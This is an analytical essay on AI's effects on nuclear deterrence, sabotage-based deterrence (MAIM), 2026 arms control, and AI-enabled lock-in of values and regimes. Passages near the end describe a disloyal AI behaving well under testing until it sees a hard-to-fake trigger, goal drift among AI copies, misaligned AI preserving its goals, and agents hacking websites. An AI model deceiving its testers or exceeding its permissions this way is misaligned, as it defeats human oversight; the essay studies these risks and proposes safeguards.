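A country can retaliate only if someone with authority survives, understands what has happened and can contact its forces. Faster missiles leave less time to do this. Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near the coast could arrive in under ten minutes, while leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. MacAskill and Moorhouse quote Robert Kennedy, who took part in the Cuban missile crisis negotiations, as saying that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks".

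A cyberattack could interfere with nuclear forces without destroying anything. A "wonder weapon" is a sudden invention that gives its owner a decisive lead. Mitre's main example is an AI that finds flaws in computer systems so well that it makes possible a "splendid first cyber strike", an attack that leaves the victim unable to strike back with its own cyberweapons. Disabling the victim's nuclear forces would be harder.

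*The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Arms Control Association) judges it highly unlikely that the United States could or would hack an enemy's nuclear systems before a disarming strike, but expects Russia and China to find the idea hard to dismiss. Cimbala adds that Cold War arsenals were so large and redundant that fairly simple command systems were enough. A combined cyber and nuclear attack is more alarming when arsenals are smaller.

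States already have ways to retaliate without their leaders. British prime ministers write letters to submarine commanders with instructions in case an attack wipes out the government, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if its leadership was dead. These arrangements make a strike on the leadership less attractive, though an automatic or delegated system could also cause a launch by mistake.

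Cyberattack needs the least construction of the three threats to retaliation, so it could arrive first in an intelligence explosion. But it is also the one an attacker could trust least, because testing it on the real system would give the target a chance to notice and fix the flaw.

Golden Dome's first stage could be stabilising, because leaders who expect to survive a surprise attack have less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a rival can't be sure that the same interceptors won't also stop its retaliation.

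### Three different reasons to attack

In a crisis, leaders who fear that an enemy is about to disarm their state might launch their weapons while they still have them, even if they would much rather have peace. Forces that can survive an attack remove most of the pressure to strike first.

Even a state that is safe today may be tempted to act against a rival's project if it believes that the project will soon be impossible to stop, perhaps because the rival plans to move its data centres underground. More submarines wouldn't help much with this fear, but evidence that the project was years from success might.

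War can also result from a coming shift in power, because the side that gains can't credibly promise to respect the other's interests afterwards. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. At even odds, fighting now is worth 40 to the declining state. If its chance of winning is about to drop to 10%, fighting later will be worth nothing, and its rival will have no reason to concede more than 20, so the declining state does better by fighting now. An equal, permanent split would be better for both than war, but the rival would have reason to break that deal once it was ahead. A treaty enforced by AI might eventually solve the problem.

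Small shifts in power are much less dangerous. If the declining state's odds fell only to 45%, a later settlement would give it between 35 and 55, so waiting would probably be better than war. If nuclear war costs each side 1,000, fighting now is worth minus 950 to the declining state, and it should accept almost any settlement. Nuclear deterrence therefore discourages preventive war as long as retaliation is still likely.

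### Whether expecting a breakthrough is enough

Mitre warns that the race for AGI could itself cause instability, because states would act on what they believed about a rival's AI as well as on what it could do. Hendrycks and colleagues cite two precedents. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. (Scholars still argue about whether Russell wanted a war or only the threat of one.)

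For expectation alone to cause an attack, a state's leaders would have to believe five things:

1. A rival is close to a breakthrough.
2. The breakthrough would give the rival a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The rival would use that advantage against them, whatever it had promised.
4. An attack now would stop the project or delay it for long enough to matter.
5. Attacking would be less dangerous than waiting.

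Leaders could easily come to believe mistakenly that a breakthrough is close, because satellite images of a data centre can't show whether its algorithms have improved. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND essay collection, considers whether the ambiguous period before AGI could be the most dangerous.

China's government did not behave in late 2026 as if it expected to lose everything soon. Days after Washington tightened controls on China's access to AI technology, Xi Jinping hugged Trump at the airport, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over trade.

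A decisive advantage is harder to establish. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish "subnuclear dominance", which leaves nuclear deterrence working, from a "strategic monopoly", which overturns it. An AI that could shut down a country's power grid would be a terrible weapon, but the country's nuclear-armed submarines could still retaliate. A state seeking a monopoly would have to overcome almost all of the other side's nuclear forces, including any it had not found.

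Rivals could plausibly distrust the winner, despite some evidence of restraint. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly against the Soviet Union, but it had few bombs at first, and Stalin did not count on American goodwill.

The success of an attack on an AI project would depend on how much of the project is physical. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret nuclear programme. A strike on data centres could destroy chips that take years to replace, but the researchers would keep their knowledge and might have copies of the model elsewhere. A few months' delay might be enough if the two sides were close, but it would achieve little against a rival several years ahead.

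Whether attacking looks better to leaders than waiting depends on their guesses about the risks of each. Suppose they see a 30% chance that their rival will subjugate them, and think an attack would halve it, removing 15 percentage points of risk. If the attack has a 20% chance of starting a nuclear war, and they regard that as equally bad, waiting looks better. If they instead put the chance of subjugation at 60%, the attack removes 30 points, and attacking looks better.

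In the two historical cases, the United States chose to wait and let the Soviet Union and then China become nuclear powers, though at the time it feared a more dangerous rival, not permanent domination. The five beliefs together are unlikely to justify a nuclear attack on a country that can retaliate, but they could much more easily justify sabotage, which might lead to an unintended war.

### Deterrence by sabotage

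Hendrycks and colleagues propose Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which the threat of sabotage creates stability. Under MAIM, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to disable the project. They might secretly degrade a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Rivals would have reason to do this whether they expected the state to control its AI or to lose control of it. Knowing this, states should be deterred from making such a bid.

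"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter rivals from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage their projects, already describes relations between the leading AI powers, because these projects are fairly easy to sabotage. To keep MAIM stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and let others see enough of what happens inside them. It combines MAIM with controls that keep dangerous AI from terrorists and with competition in chips and military strength.

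Covert sabotage has sometimes worked without starting an immediate war. Around 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, and Iran did not go to war in response. But Iran had no nuclear weapons, and the worm delayed its programme without ending it.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that MAIM would slow both sides, but objects that it depends on threats of military escalation. If AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. A state that expected sabotage would have good reason to build that resistance, and might also hurry to finish before its rivals could act.

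MAIM also has a less clear trigger than nuclear deterrence, in which a state retaliates after an unmistakable nuclear explosion. Under MAIM, a state has to sabotage a rival's project before the dangerous AI exists, so it must judge for itself where ordinary research ends and a bid for dominance begins. If software alone can drive an intelligence explosion, other states may be unable to tell from outside when a project crosses that line, and sabotage would be least reliable when it seemed most needed.

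Accidents could look like sabotage too. OpenAI has acknowledged that its autonomous agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says that if a similar incident occurred between the US and China, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

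### Arms control in late 2026

#### Nuclear weapons

The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 delivery vehicles and provided for on-site inspections, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. Lewis and Stein's *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. By the autumn, *Садитесь, тройка!* in the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that there were no formal limits, tacit understandings or negotiations for the first time since the 1970s. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidental war remain in force, but they don't limit arsenals.

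Russia offered to keep New START's limits on warheads for another year if the United States did the same. The United States did not want to limit its arsenal while China expanded its own, and it wants any new agreement to include China. China refuses because its arsenal is much smaller. Russia also wants British and French weapons included, and France has announced that it will build more warheads and stop publishing how many it has.

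On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no timetable and announced no arms-control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the statement set no ambitious goals.

Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used the same words in 1985, and two arms treaties followed within six years. Before those treaties, their 1986 talks on far deeper cuts broke down over Reagan's plan for missile defence, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. Golden Dome could cause the same difficulty if serious negotiations begin.

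#### Autonomous weapons and AI

Talks on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike, also made limited progress in November. The 128 states in the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons gave experts two years to develop an international instrument.

Diplomats could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban on autonomous weapons (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). Experts will recommend whether the instrument should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026, and 163 states had called for negotiations the month before.

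Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might do little to preserve nuclear deterrence. The debate over these weapons is mainly about protecting civilians and keeping people responsible for attacks. A drone that followed a submarine and reported its position would not attack anything, so the treaty might not cover it.

The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also reports China's vaguer account, in which AI is to stay under human control. Neither account explains how one country could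 check the other's compliance. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that an arms-control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

### Warning signs and limits that outsiders could check

Researchers could begin by ranking capabilities by how much they would reduce the number of warheads that arrive, using ranges instead of single estimates. They could then ask how much notice a rival would get and whether inspectors could enforce a limit. A first attempt might look like this:

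| Capability | Possible early signs | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking submarines | Underwater drones and seabed sensors near patrol areas | Little, unless states agreed on areas where drones may not go |
| Finding mobile launchers | Many more radar satellites | The number of satellites, but not the software that analyses their images |
| Missile defence | Interceptor factories and repeated tests | The number and location of large interceptors |
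| Cyberattack on command systems | Very few | Almost nothing |

Negotiators may not need to limit every capability. The number of warheads that reach their targets depends on the share that survives a first strike multiplied by the share that gets past missile defences, so a strict limit on one capability partly makes up for the lack of a limit on the other. In the example, a treaty that banned missile defences would let 200 warheads arrive even if better tracking allowed a first strike to destroy 80% of the arsenal. Interceptors are easier to count than algorithms, and researchers can study thirty years of experience with the 1972 treaty. They could also work out what size of defence would protect against a single accidental launch, which could involve five to ten warheads according to War on the Rocks, while leaving retaliation credible.

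Oceanographers could publish estimates of how far away existing sensors can detect a quiet submarine and how much better signal processing could extend that range. If background noise in the ocean sets the limit, better software won't help much. If existing recordings already contain signals that analysts miss, there could be very little warning before submarines become easier to detect. Some of this work would need to stay secret.

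Simulations could test how leaders react to an expected breakthrough. RAND runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants play senior American officials who must recommend a response to a development in AI. Organisers could give different groups the same crisis but vary how certain the intelligence is, how long leaders have to act and whether the country's submarines are still safe. If groups with safe submarines chose sabotage as often as the others, protecting nuclear forces would not be enough to prevent it.

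## What lock-in means and whether advanced AI makes it possible

A government that could disarm all its rivals would be safe from foreign armies, but it might still not last. Its leaders would grow old, its generals could turn on them, and a later generation could want something else. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove these internal threats too, and that people could use it to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen set of values for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

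### What counts as lock-in

Finnveden and colleagues say that a feature of the long-run future becomes locked in at a certain time if its outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They mean the uncertainty of an observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. The people living through the lock-in might not notice it.

Suppose four forms of government are equally likely to prevail in the long run. An event that raised the chance of one to 97% and cut the others to 1% each would lock in the form of government. An event that raised that chance only from 25% to 30% would be ordinary path dependence, in which later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone differently. MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that no sharp line separates the two, because nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable".

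Something can last a long time without being locked in. The Alps will probably still exist in a million years, but no event in human history settled that, because it was never in doubt. A dynasty could rule for 500 years and leave the distant future as open as before.

Human extinction counts as lock-in because it determines almost everything about humanity's future, but it may not determine what happens to this part of the universe. MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, it is more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he sees roughly an even chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If those replacements were as good as human civilisation, preventing extinction could be worth about 75% less than it first appears.

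Finnveden and colleagues worry most about global value lock-in. This happens when all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than before and are very unlikely to adopt any others for at least millions of years.

### Hard cases

Definitions of lock-in differ on whether it includes the rule of an immortal dictator who could free his subjects but never will. Ord's book *The Precipice* describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of the future are "almost impossible to change". By that definition, the dictator's subjects are not clearly locked in, because he could change everything. By Finnveden and colleagues' definition, they are locked in as long as he is very unlikely to do so. But his yearly chance of changing his mind must be extremely small for his rule to last. If it were 1%, he would have about an even chance of changing his mind within 70 years. For his rule to have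 an even chance of lasting a million years, the yearly chance could be only about one in 1.4 million.

A society might alternate between democracy and military rule at irregular intervals, unable to stop. Nobody could predict which it will have in the year 100,000, so neither form of government is locked in. The cycle is locked in, though, because it will predictably continue. MacAskill uses boom-and-bust cycles to show why a definition that requires one fixed state would be too narrow. People applying the concept therefore have to say which feature of a society is locked in.

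A constitution that allows its own revision can also lock in the procedure for changing laws while leaving the laws themselves open to change. If AI enforced a rule that three-fifths of voters can change any other law, the voting rule would be permanent but the laws would not. Finnveden and colleagues describe such institutions as stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. If the voters could also change the three-fifths rule, very little would be locked in. A ban on revision can also fail. Bolivia's 1828 constitution forbade any amendment for ten years, but the country had a new constitution by 1831.

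### How an institution could last for millions of years

#### Storing values

Written laws preserve only a little of what their writers thought. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new technology. An AI that had spent years discussing a constitution with its founders could judge cases the founders never imagined, and so could a digital copy of a founder's brain, if anyone learns to make one.

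Computers can keep such a mind almost perfectly intact. Suppose that each stored copy has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a particular bit wrong before the next check. If a computer keeps three copies and goes with the majority, it gets the bit wrong only if at least two copies are wrong, which has a chance of about three in a trillion. With five copies, the chance is about one in a hundred quadrillion. Engineers can protect calculations in a similar way, and the extra hardware per operation grows only with the logarithm of the number of operations. All this assumes that errors are independent, but a meteor would destroy every copy in a building, so the institution would have to keep copies far apart.

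#### Getting AI to pursue them

An AI can store a goal perfectly and still not pursue it. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a highly capable AI will do what its makers intend, but Finnveden and colleagues think lock-in needs only an easier version of alignment. AI at about human level would be enough. A dominant institution could ban unaligned AI, so the aligned AI would not have to outcompete it, and its makers could use slow and expensive safety checks. They might also accept an AI that only roughly shared their values, since the alternative would be to trust many generations of human successors.

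An aligned AI might not stay aligned. It has to learn about the world, and learning sometimes changes what humans want. An institution could reset its AIs often and have less experienced copies supervise the others. For important decisions, it could start fresh copies of the original AI, brief each one differently and take a vote. If each of nine copies had an independent 10% chance of drifting, a majority would drift less than once in a thousand votes.

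Voting doesn't help, though, if one clever argument changes all nine copies in the same way. Finnveden and colleagues reply that the institution could keep its AIs away from such arguments, stop research in philosophy or, in the extreme, halt technological progress. They acknowledge that institutions willing to do philosophy might all end up with similar values, whatever values they started with. In that case, only institutions that refused to do philosophy could lock in any values they chose.

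#### Preventing disruption

Ord estimates a one-in-10,000 chance per century that a natural disaster ends civilisation for good. At that rate, a civilisation would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years. One run by AI should be more likely to survive, because AIs don't catch diseases and could use nuclear power if dust from an asteroid or volcano blocked sunlight.

People would be harder to guard against. Finnveden and colleagues assume an institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which could assign a loyal AI to watch each person on Earth. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, one watcher for each of 8.3 billion people would cost about $730 trillion a year, or around six times world output. Finnveden and colleagues say the price of computing has fallen between six-fold and 300-fold per decade.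 A six-fold fall would reduce the annual cost to roughly the whole of world output, and a 300-fold fall would reduce it to about 2%. Constant surveillance would therefore be affordable only with far cheaper computing or a far larger economy, and an intelligence explosion could bring both.

They also think the institution might need only to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, setting up a rival power or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

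Finnveden and colleagues consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid but are less sure about keeping AI loyal. Leaving aside interference by aliens, they think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years. They claim that lock-in is feasible but don't estimate how likely it is to happen. Their argument also depends heavily on the assumption of dominance. They imagine most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution, but governments can't agree on an agenda for a UN space committee and are a long way from an agreement of that kind.

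### What has ended regimes in the past

*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) records when and how more than 1,900 regimes in 197 countries and territories ended between 1789 and 2016. It defines a regime as the formal and informal rules for choosing leaders and keeping them in power.

#### Death and succession

A leader's natural death seems to be the rarest way for a regime to end. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer. But they also cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. Both can be right, because a regime can survive its leader's death and still change course, as the Soviet one did after Stalin. Stopping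 ageing through medicine or handing power to an AI would remove this source of change.

#### Revolt

Coups of all kinds are the most common ending in the data. They succeed because soldiers take part or stand aside. An army of reliably loyal AIs would do neither, and it could put down an uprising that would overwhelm human police.

However, loyal AIs would not stop rulers from changing the system. In the largest category in the data, those in power guide the change, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or granting a colony self-rule. Many of those rulers gave in to pressure that an AI army would relieve. Others may have wanted the change, and to prevent that, a founder would have to bind future rulers as well as their subjects.

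#### Invasion and foreign example

Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years before other countries destroyed it. Foreigners can also unsettle a regime by living better than its own people. Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were visibly richer and happier. A world government would have no foreign countries to invade it or to make its people envious. A single country might also hold off outsiders if defence were much easier than attack.

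#### New technology

Farming brought people together in larger groups, which favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Technological shocks like these would end at technological maturity, when a society has invented nearly everything it ever will. Before then, a group with a big enough lead could absorb the shocks or forbid the research that would cause them.

Removing one or two of these causes would not come close to producing lock-in. Suppose 4% of regimes collapse each year and coups account for half of those collapses. Half of all regimes would be gone in 17 years, and abolishing coups would only extend that to 34 years. Removing the causes of nine-tenths of collapses would extend it to about 170 years. A regime could last a million years only if almost every cause disappeared, including causes that nobody has listed.

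### Treaties, heirs and altered minds

MacAskill describes how a dominant power could turn this into a working constitution. It would train an AI to understand the constitution and be motivated to enforce it, and design every military and police robot to obey that AI. It would store copies of the AI in many places and regularly start up the original to check that later versions hadn't strayed. He compares consulting the original to a Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton.

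Two rival countries could bind themselves in the same way by agreeing on a treaty and building all their military and police AIs to uphold it. Each would then have a reason to keep its word after the balance of power shifted, which would remove one of the main motives for preventive war. But each would first have to verify that the other's AIs were loyal to the treaty and that it had no hidden ones. MacAskill thinks such verification is possible in principle if researchers learn to read an AI's goals from its internal workings.

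Values could also last without anyone enforcing them. Most new minds after AGI will probably be AIs, and their makers will choose what those AIs want. Parents might one day choose their children's preferences too. A dictator would not need secret police if all his subjects had been designed to love him. Even in a free society, people might pass their own moral views on to the next generation in this way, so that children no longer come to reject their parents' mistakes.

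Adults may also learn to edit their own beliefs and loyalties. A believer could make their faith immune to evidence, or a party member could make their loyalty permanent to prove it to other members. MacAskill thinks social pressure could spread the practice well beyond fanatics. This would matter most if people who did this also held power for a very long time.

Concentrated power makes lock-in easier because it removes competitors who might force a change. A world dictator could still reflect and give up power, but would never have to defend their views against critics. If power stays divided, a lasting advantage of defence over attack could make the division permanent, most plausibly between star systems.

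| Mechanism | Source of change it removes | Does it need solved alignment? |
|---|---|---|
| AI-enforced constitution | Disloyal officials, shifting interpretation | Yes |
| AI-enforced treaty | Broken promises between states | Yes, and each side must be able to verify it |
| Much longer human lives | Succession | No |
| Digital copies of a ruler | Succession, disloyalty | Perhaps not, but the copies might fall out with each other |
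| Designed AI successors | Differences between generations | Yes |
| Designed children | Differences between generations | No |
| Self-modification by humans | Changes of mind | No |
| Concentrated power | Competition | Not to gain it, but probably to keep it for very long |
| Lasting defence dominance | Conquest | No |
| Technological maturity | Disruptive inventions | No |

Several mechanisms in the table don't directly require alignment, but people might need AI's help to invent them soon. Failing to solve alignment wouldn't prevent lock-in either. Finnveden and colleagues think the likely result would be rule by misaligned AI, and an AI that wanted to preserve its goals could use many of the same methods.

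### Lock-in escape velocity

A ruler does not need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can at first guarantee their power for only ten years. They use those years to secure another twenty, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders may not intend to rule forever. They might begin surveillance to stop terrorists from making bioweapons and decide later what else to do with it.

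Whether leaders can stay in power indefinitely depends on how quickly their risk of losing it falls. Suppose they have a 10% chance of losing power in the first term, and each term is twice as long as the one before.

| Chance of losing power | Still in power after 5 terms (310 years) | After 17 terms (1.3 million years) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves each term | 82% | 81% | 81% |
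| Stays at 10% each term | 59% | 17% | 0% |

If the risk halves each term, the leaders face nearly all of the danger in the first few terms. Their chance of surviving every term is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.975 and so on, which approaches about 81%. If the risk stays at 10%, they are certain to lose power eventually, but because the terms keep doubling in length, they still have a one-in-six chance of lasting more than a million years. If the risk falls more slowly, to 5%, then 3.3%, then 2.5%, they are also certain to lose power eventually, but they have about a 70% chance of getting through the first 17 terms.

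MacAskill infers that the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. He thinks someone could already reach that point, given how soon AGI may arrive. Most of the remaining threats to such a ruler would come in the first few decades, so opponents would have to act early, when the ruler's powers might still look modest and temporary.

### How long constitutions and regimes have lasted

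So far, hardly any institution has behaved like this. In *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions*, Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton (2007) tracked 792 national constitutions adopted since 1789 and found that they lasted 17 years on average. States had replaced or suspended half of them by age 18, and only 19% survived to 50. Their later book, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the halfway point at 19 years. *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (The Local, 2014) reports that only 14 of about 900 constitutions had reached 100 by 2014, though many of the others had been adopted less than a century earlier.

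Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions were most at risk at around 10 and 35 years old, and that the risk eased only near 50. This doesn't fit escape velocity, under which the risk should fall quickly with age. Even very old constitutions can be replaced, as Sweden's was in 1974 after 165 years. The average lifespan of constitutions has also fallen, from 21 years before the end of the First World War to 12 years since.

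Half of constitutions disappear within 18 years, which implies a risk of about 32% per decade, about three times the 10% in an example like MacAskill's. If a ruler started at 32% and halved the risk with each doubling of the term, the chance of lasting forever would still be about 48%. The historical record suggests a high starting risk but doesn't rule out escape velocity. It shows that nobody has managed the repeated halving without new technology.

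A country's constitution also doesn't always change along with its rulers or values. The Dominican Republic went through 29 constitutions while staying authoritarian for most of its history, and Chile kept Pinochet's constitution, with many amendments, after it became a democracy. Data on regimes are a closer measure of changes in rulers and values. Djuve and colleagues found that 1% to 5% of regimes broke down in a typical year between 1880 and the First World War. At those rates, half would be gone in 14 to 69 years. However, they define a new regime broadly. Giving women the vote in a country with competitive elections counts as one, and they count 925 regimes in the years that overlap with an earlier dataset, which has 487.

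Regime breakdowns also come in waves. About a fifth of all regimes fell in 1848, including the long-lived Habsburg regime in Hungary and a provisional government in Modena that had lasted less than five months. A ruler who seems safer every year may just not have faced such a wave yet.

Elkins and colleagues think ambitious leaders are the main threat to constitutions, especially in wars and other crises. When a constitution gets in a leader's way, it is more likely to survive if other people enforce it or if it is easy to amend. In 1937 Brazil's president, Getúlio Vargas, scrapped a three-year-old constitution that would have stopped his re-election. In the 1990s other Latin American presidents with easier amendment rules changed their term limits instead. So anyone who wants a constitution to last may do better to make it easy to amend. AI enforcement could change that, because a president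 can't scrap a constitution if the army follows it rather than his orders.

### Whether the effects would wash out

Many people doubt that anything done now could still matter in a million years. They argue that the effects of almost everything people did in the Bronze Age have faded, so the effects of whatever the first owners of AGI do will probably fade too. MacAskill replies that past change doesn't guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably and then settles in one slot. Death, rebellion and invention have kept societies changing, but technology could stop them from doing so.

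The roulette-ball comparison shows that history could settle, but not when. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. At 0.1% a year, this would be more than 99% likely within 5,000 years. That is a good argument for lock-in at some point, provided stable states exist, but it gives only about a 10% chance in the next century. The case for lock-in this century depends on AGI arriving soon and on someone choosing to use it to lock society in. MacAskill guesses, without giving a calculation, that the expected variance in how well the future goes will shrink by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover.

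He also has a good reply to people who accept the wash-out argument but make an exception for AI takeover. An AI that displaced humanity would probably build its own civilisation. Anyone who thinks that would be worse than human rule is already claiming to predict something about how good the distant future will be.

#### Rivals

The wash-out argument is stronger if no one power dominates. A reader commenting on Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks what would happen if several locked-in institutions with conflicting values fought each other forever. Natural selection might then determine which survived, and the future would be no more settled than the course of evolution. Treaties or strong defences could prevent this, but both depend on technology that may never work well enough. Even an institution that ruled all of Earth could meet stronger aliens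 over billions of years.

Finnveden and colleagues' main uncertainty about a dominant institution is cybersecurity, because one successful hack could do more damage if a single system controls everything. Identical copies of an AI protect against accidents but have the same security flaws.

#### Imperfect alignment

A disloyal AI could pass every test by behaving well until it sees a signal its testers can't produce. For example, the factors of a very large number are extremely hard to find but easy to check, so an AI could wait for someone to supply them. Finnveden and colleagues suggest supervising the AI closely whenever something so unusual appears, and looking inside it for hidden plans. So far, researchers understand only small parts of neural networks in detail. Until they understand much more, nobody could sensibly trust an AI with a constitution meant to be permanent, though a dictator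 with few alternatives might do so anyway.

### Feedback between chatbots and their users

Ordinary chatbot use might also entrench beliefs without a ruler imposing them. A language model learns opinions from people's writing and repeats them to its users, whose later writing helps to train the next model. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studied whether this loop could entrench false beliefs.

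They began with a mathematical model in which many users estimate an unknown quantity from their own noisy measurements. Each user also consults an AI, whose answer combines everyone's estimates. Users treat that answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimate, so they count the same evidence twice. The AI then learns from their inflated confidence, and the loop repeats.

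The result depends on (N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂, where N − 1 is the number of users, λ₁ is how much weight the AI gives each user, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. A λ₂ of 1 means users trust the AI as much as they trust themselves. If the product is above 1, the group never reaches the truth, however many measurements it takes. With 100 users, the product exceeds 1 if both weights are slightly above 0.1.

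How easily the group crosses that threshold depends heavily on how much weight the AI gives each user. If it gave each of the 100 a weight of one-hundredth, the group would go wrong only if people trusted the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. The users in their model also never talk to each other or check facts together.

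Next they ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played both 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions taken from Reddit on four topics, including population decline and the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg. On all four topics, the spread-out opinions converged near one extreme. But the researchers told the simulated people how much to trust the authority, and a language model playing a person may give in more easily than a real person would.

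The real-world evidence comes from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that some 167,000 people had with versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over a year. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster whenever a new version trained on newer human data replaces the old one.

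On those topics, variety fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes with enough data. Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users to check that the change wasn't just due to different people using the site. All six measures pointed to a loss of variety, but only two were statistically significant, and the main one narrowly missed significance.

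They say they don't know why variety dropped after the updates, and that other things could have changed at the same time. Even a confirmed drop would fall well short of lock-in, because it wouldn't show that anyone had become unable to reconsider. People can type about fewer subjects without changing their beliefs, and can change their beliefs and later change them back. The study does give a reason to look for the loop in other data.

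### What could be studied now

Qiu and colleagues suggest a randomised trial, which an AI company could run on its own chatbot and outsiders could run with a browser extension that alters the answers people see. One group could use a chatbot that repeats the majority's views and another a chatbot that doesn't. To test for lock-in and not just influence, researchers would have to take the chatbot away, wait months, then show people good evidence against their new beliefs and see who changed their minds.

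Researchers could also test goal drift experimentally. They could give an AI a written constitution, let it work for the equivalent of several years, and then ask it and a freshly reset copy to judge the same new cases. They could repeat this with many copies given different experiences. Voting could correct the copies if they drifted in different directions, but if most drifted the same way, one of the main safeguards in *AGI and Lock-in* would fail.

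AI-enforced treaties depend on whether one side can detect a hidden loyalty in the other side's AI. To test this, one team could train a model to favour a particular country under rare conditions, and a second team could try to find the loyalty with different levels of access to the model. The results would show whether inspectors need full access to a model's internal workings, which few governments would grant, or whether less access is enough.

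Historians could look for early signs of escape velocity in the data on regimes. They could measure whether leaders' yearly risk of losing power kept falling after they abolished term limits or bought new surveillance systems, or fell once and levelled off. They could also estimate how long regimes would have lasted without coups, succession crises or foreign wars, removing each cause separately and then all of them together. If the remaining risk was still a few per cent a year, they could list what else ended those regimes and ask whether AI would prevent it.

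## When a lasting commitment is premature

Some commitments ought to last. Hardly anyone wants to make it easier for a later government to bring back slavery, and a treaty against bioweapons would do little good if it ended next year. Lock-in is a mistake when it is premature, meaning that people make a commitment before they know the relevant facts, have thought through their values or have heard from the people it will affect, even though they could safely have waited.

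### Slavery, a world constitution and the stars

The Thirteenth Amendment, which abolished slavery in the United States in 1865, was meant to be permanent, but it wasn't premature. Americans had by then seen the effects of slavery for more than two centuries. Enslaved people had made their views plain by escaping and rebelling, and any delay was a disaster for them.

Four years earlier, Congress had approved an amendment that would have barred any later amendment from giving Congress power over slavery in the states. Its supporters hoped to prevent a civil war, so they had a reason to hurry. But they did not consult the people it would have kept enslaved, and they could have sought a truce without binding every later generation. The war began before enough states could ratify the amendment.

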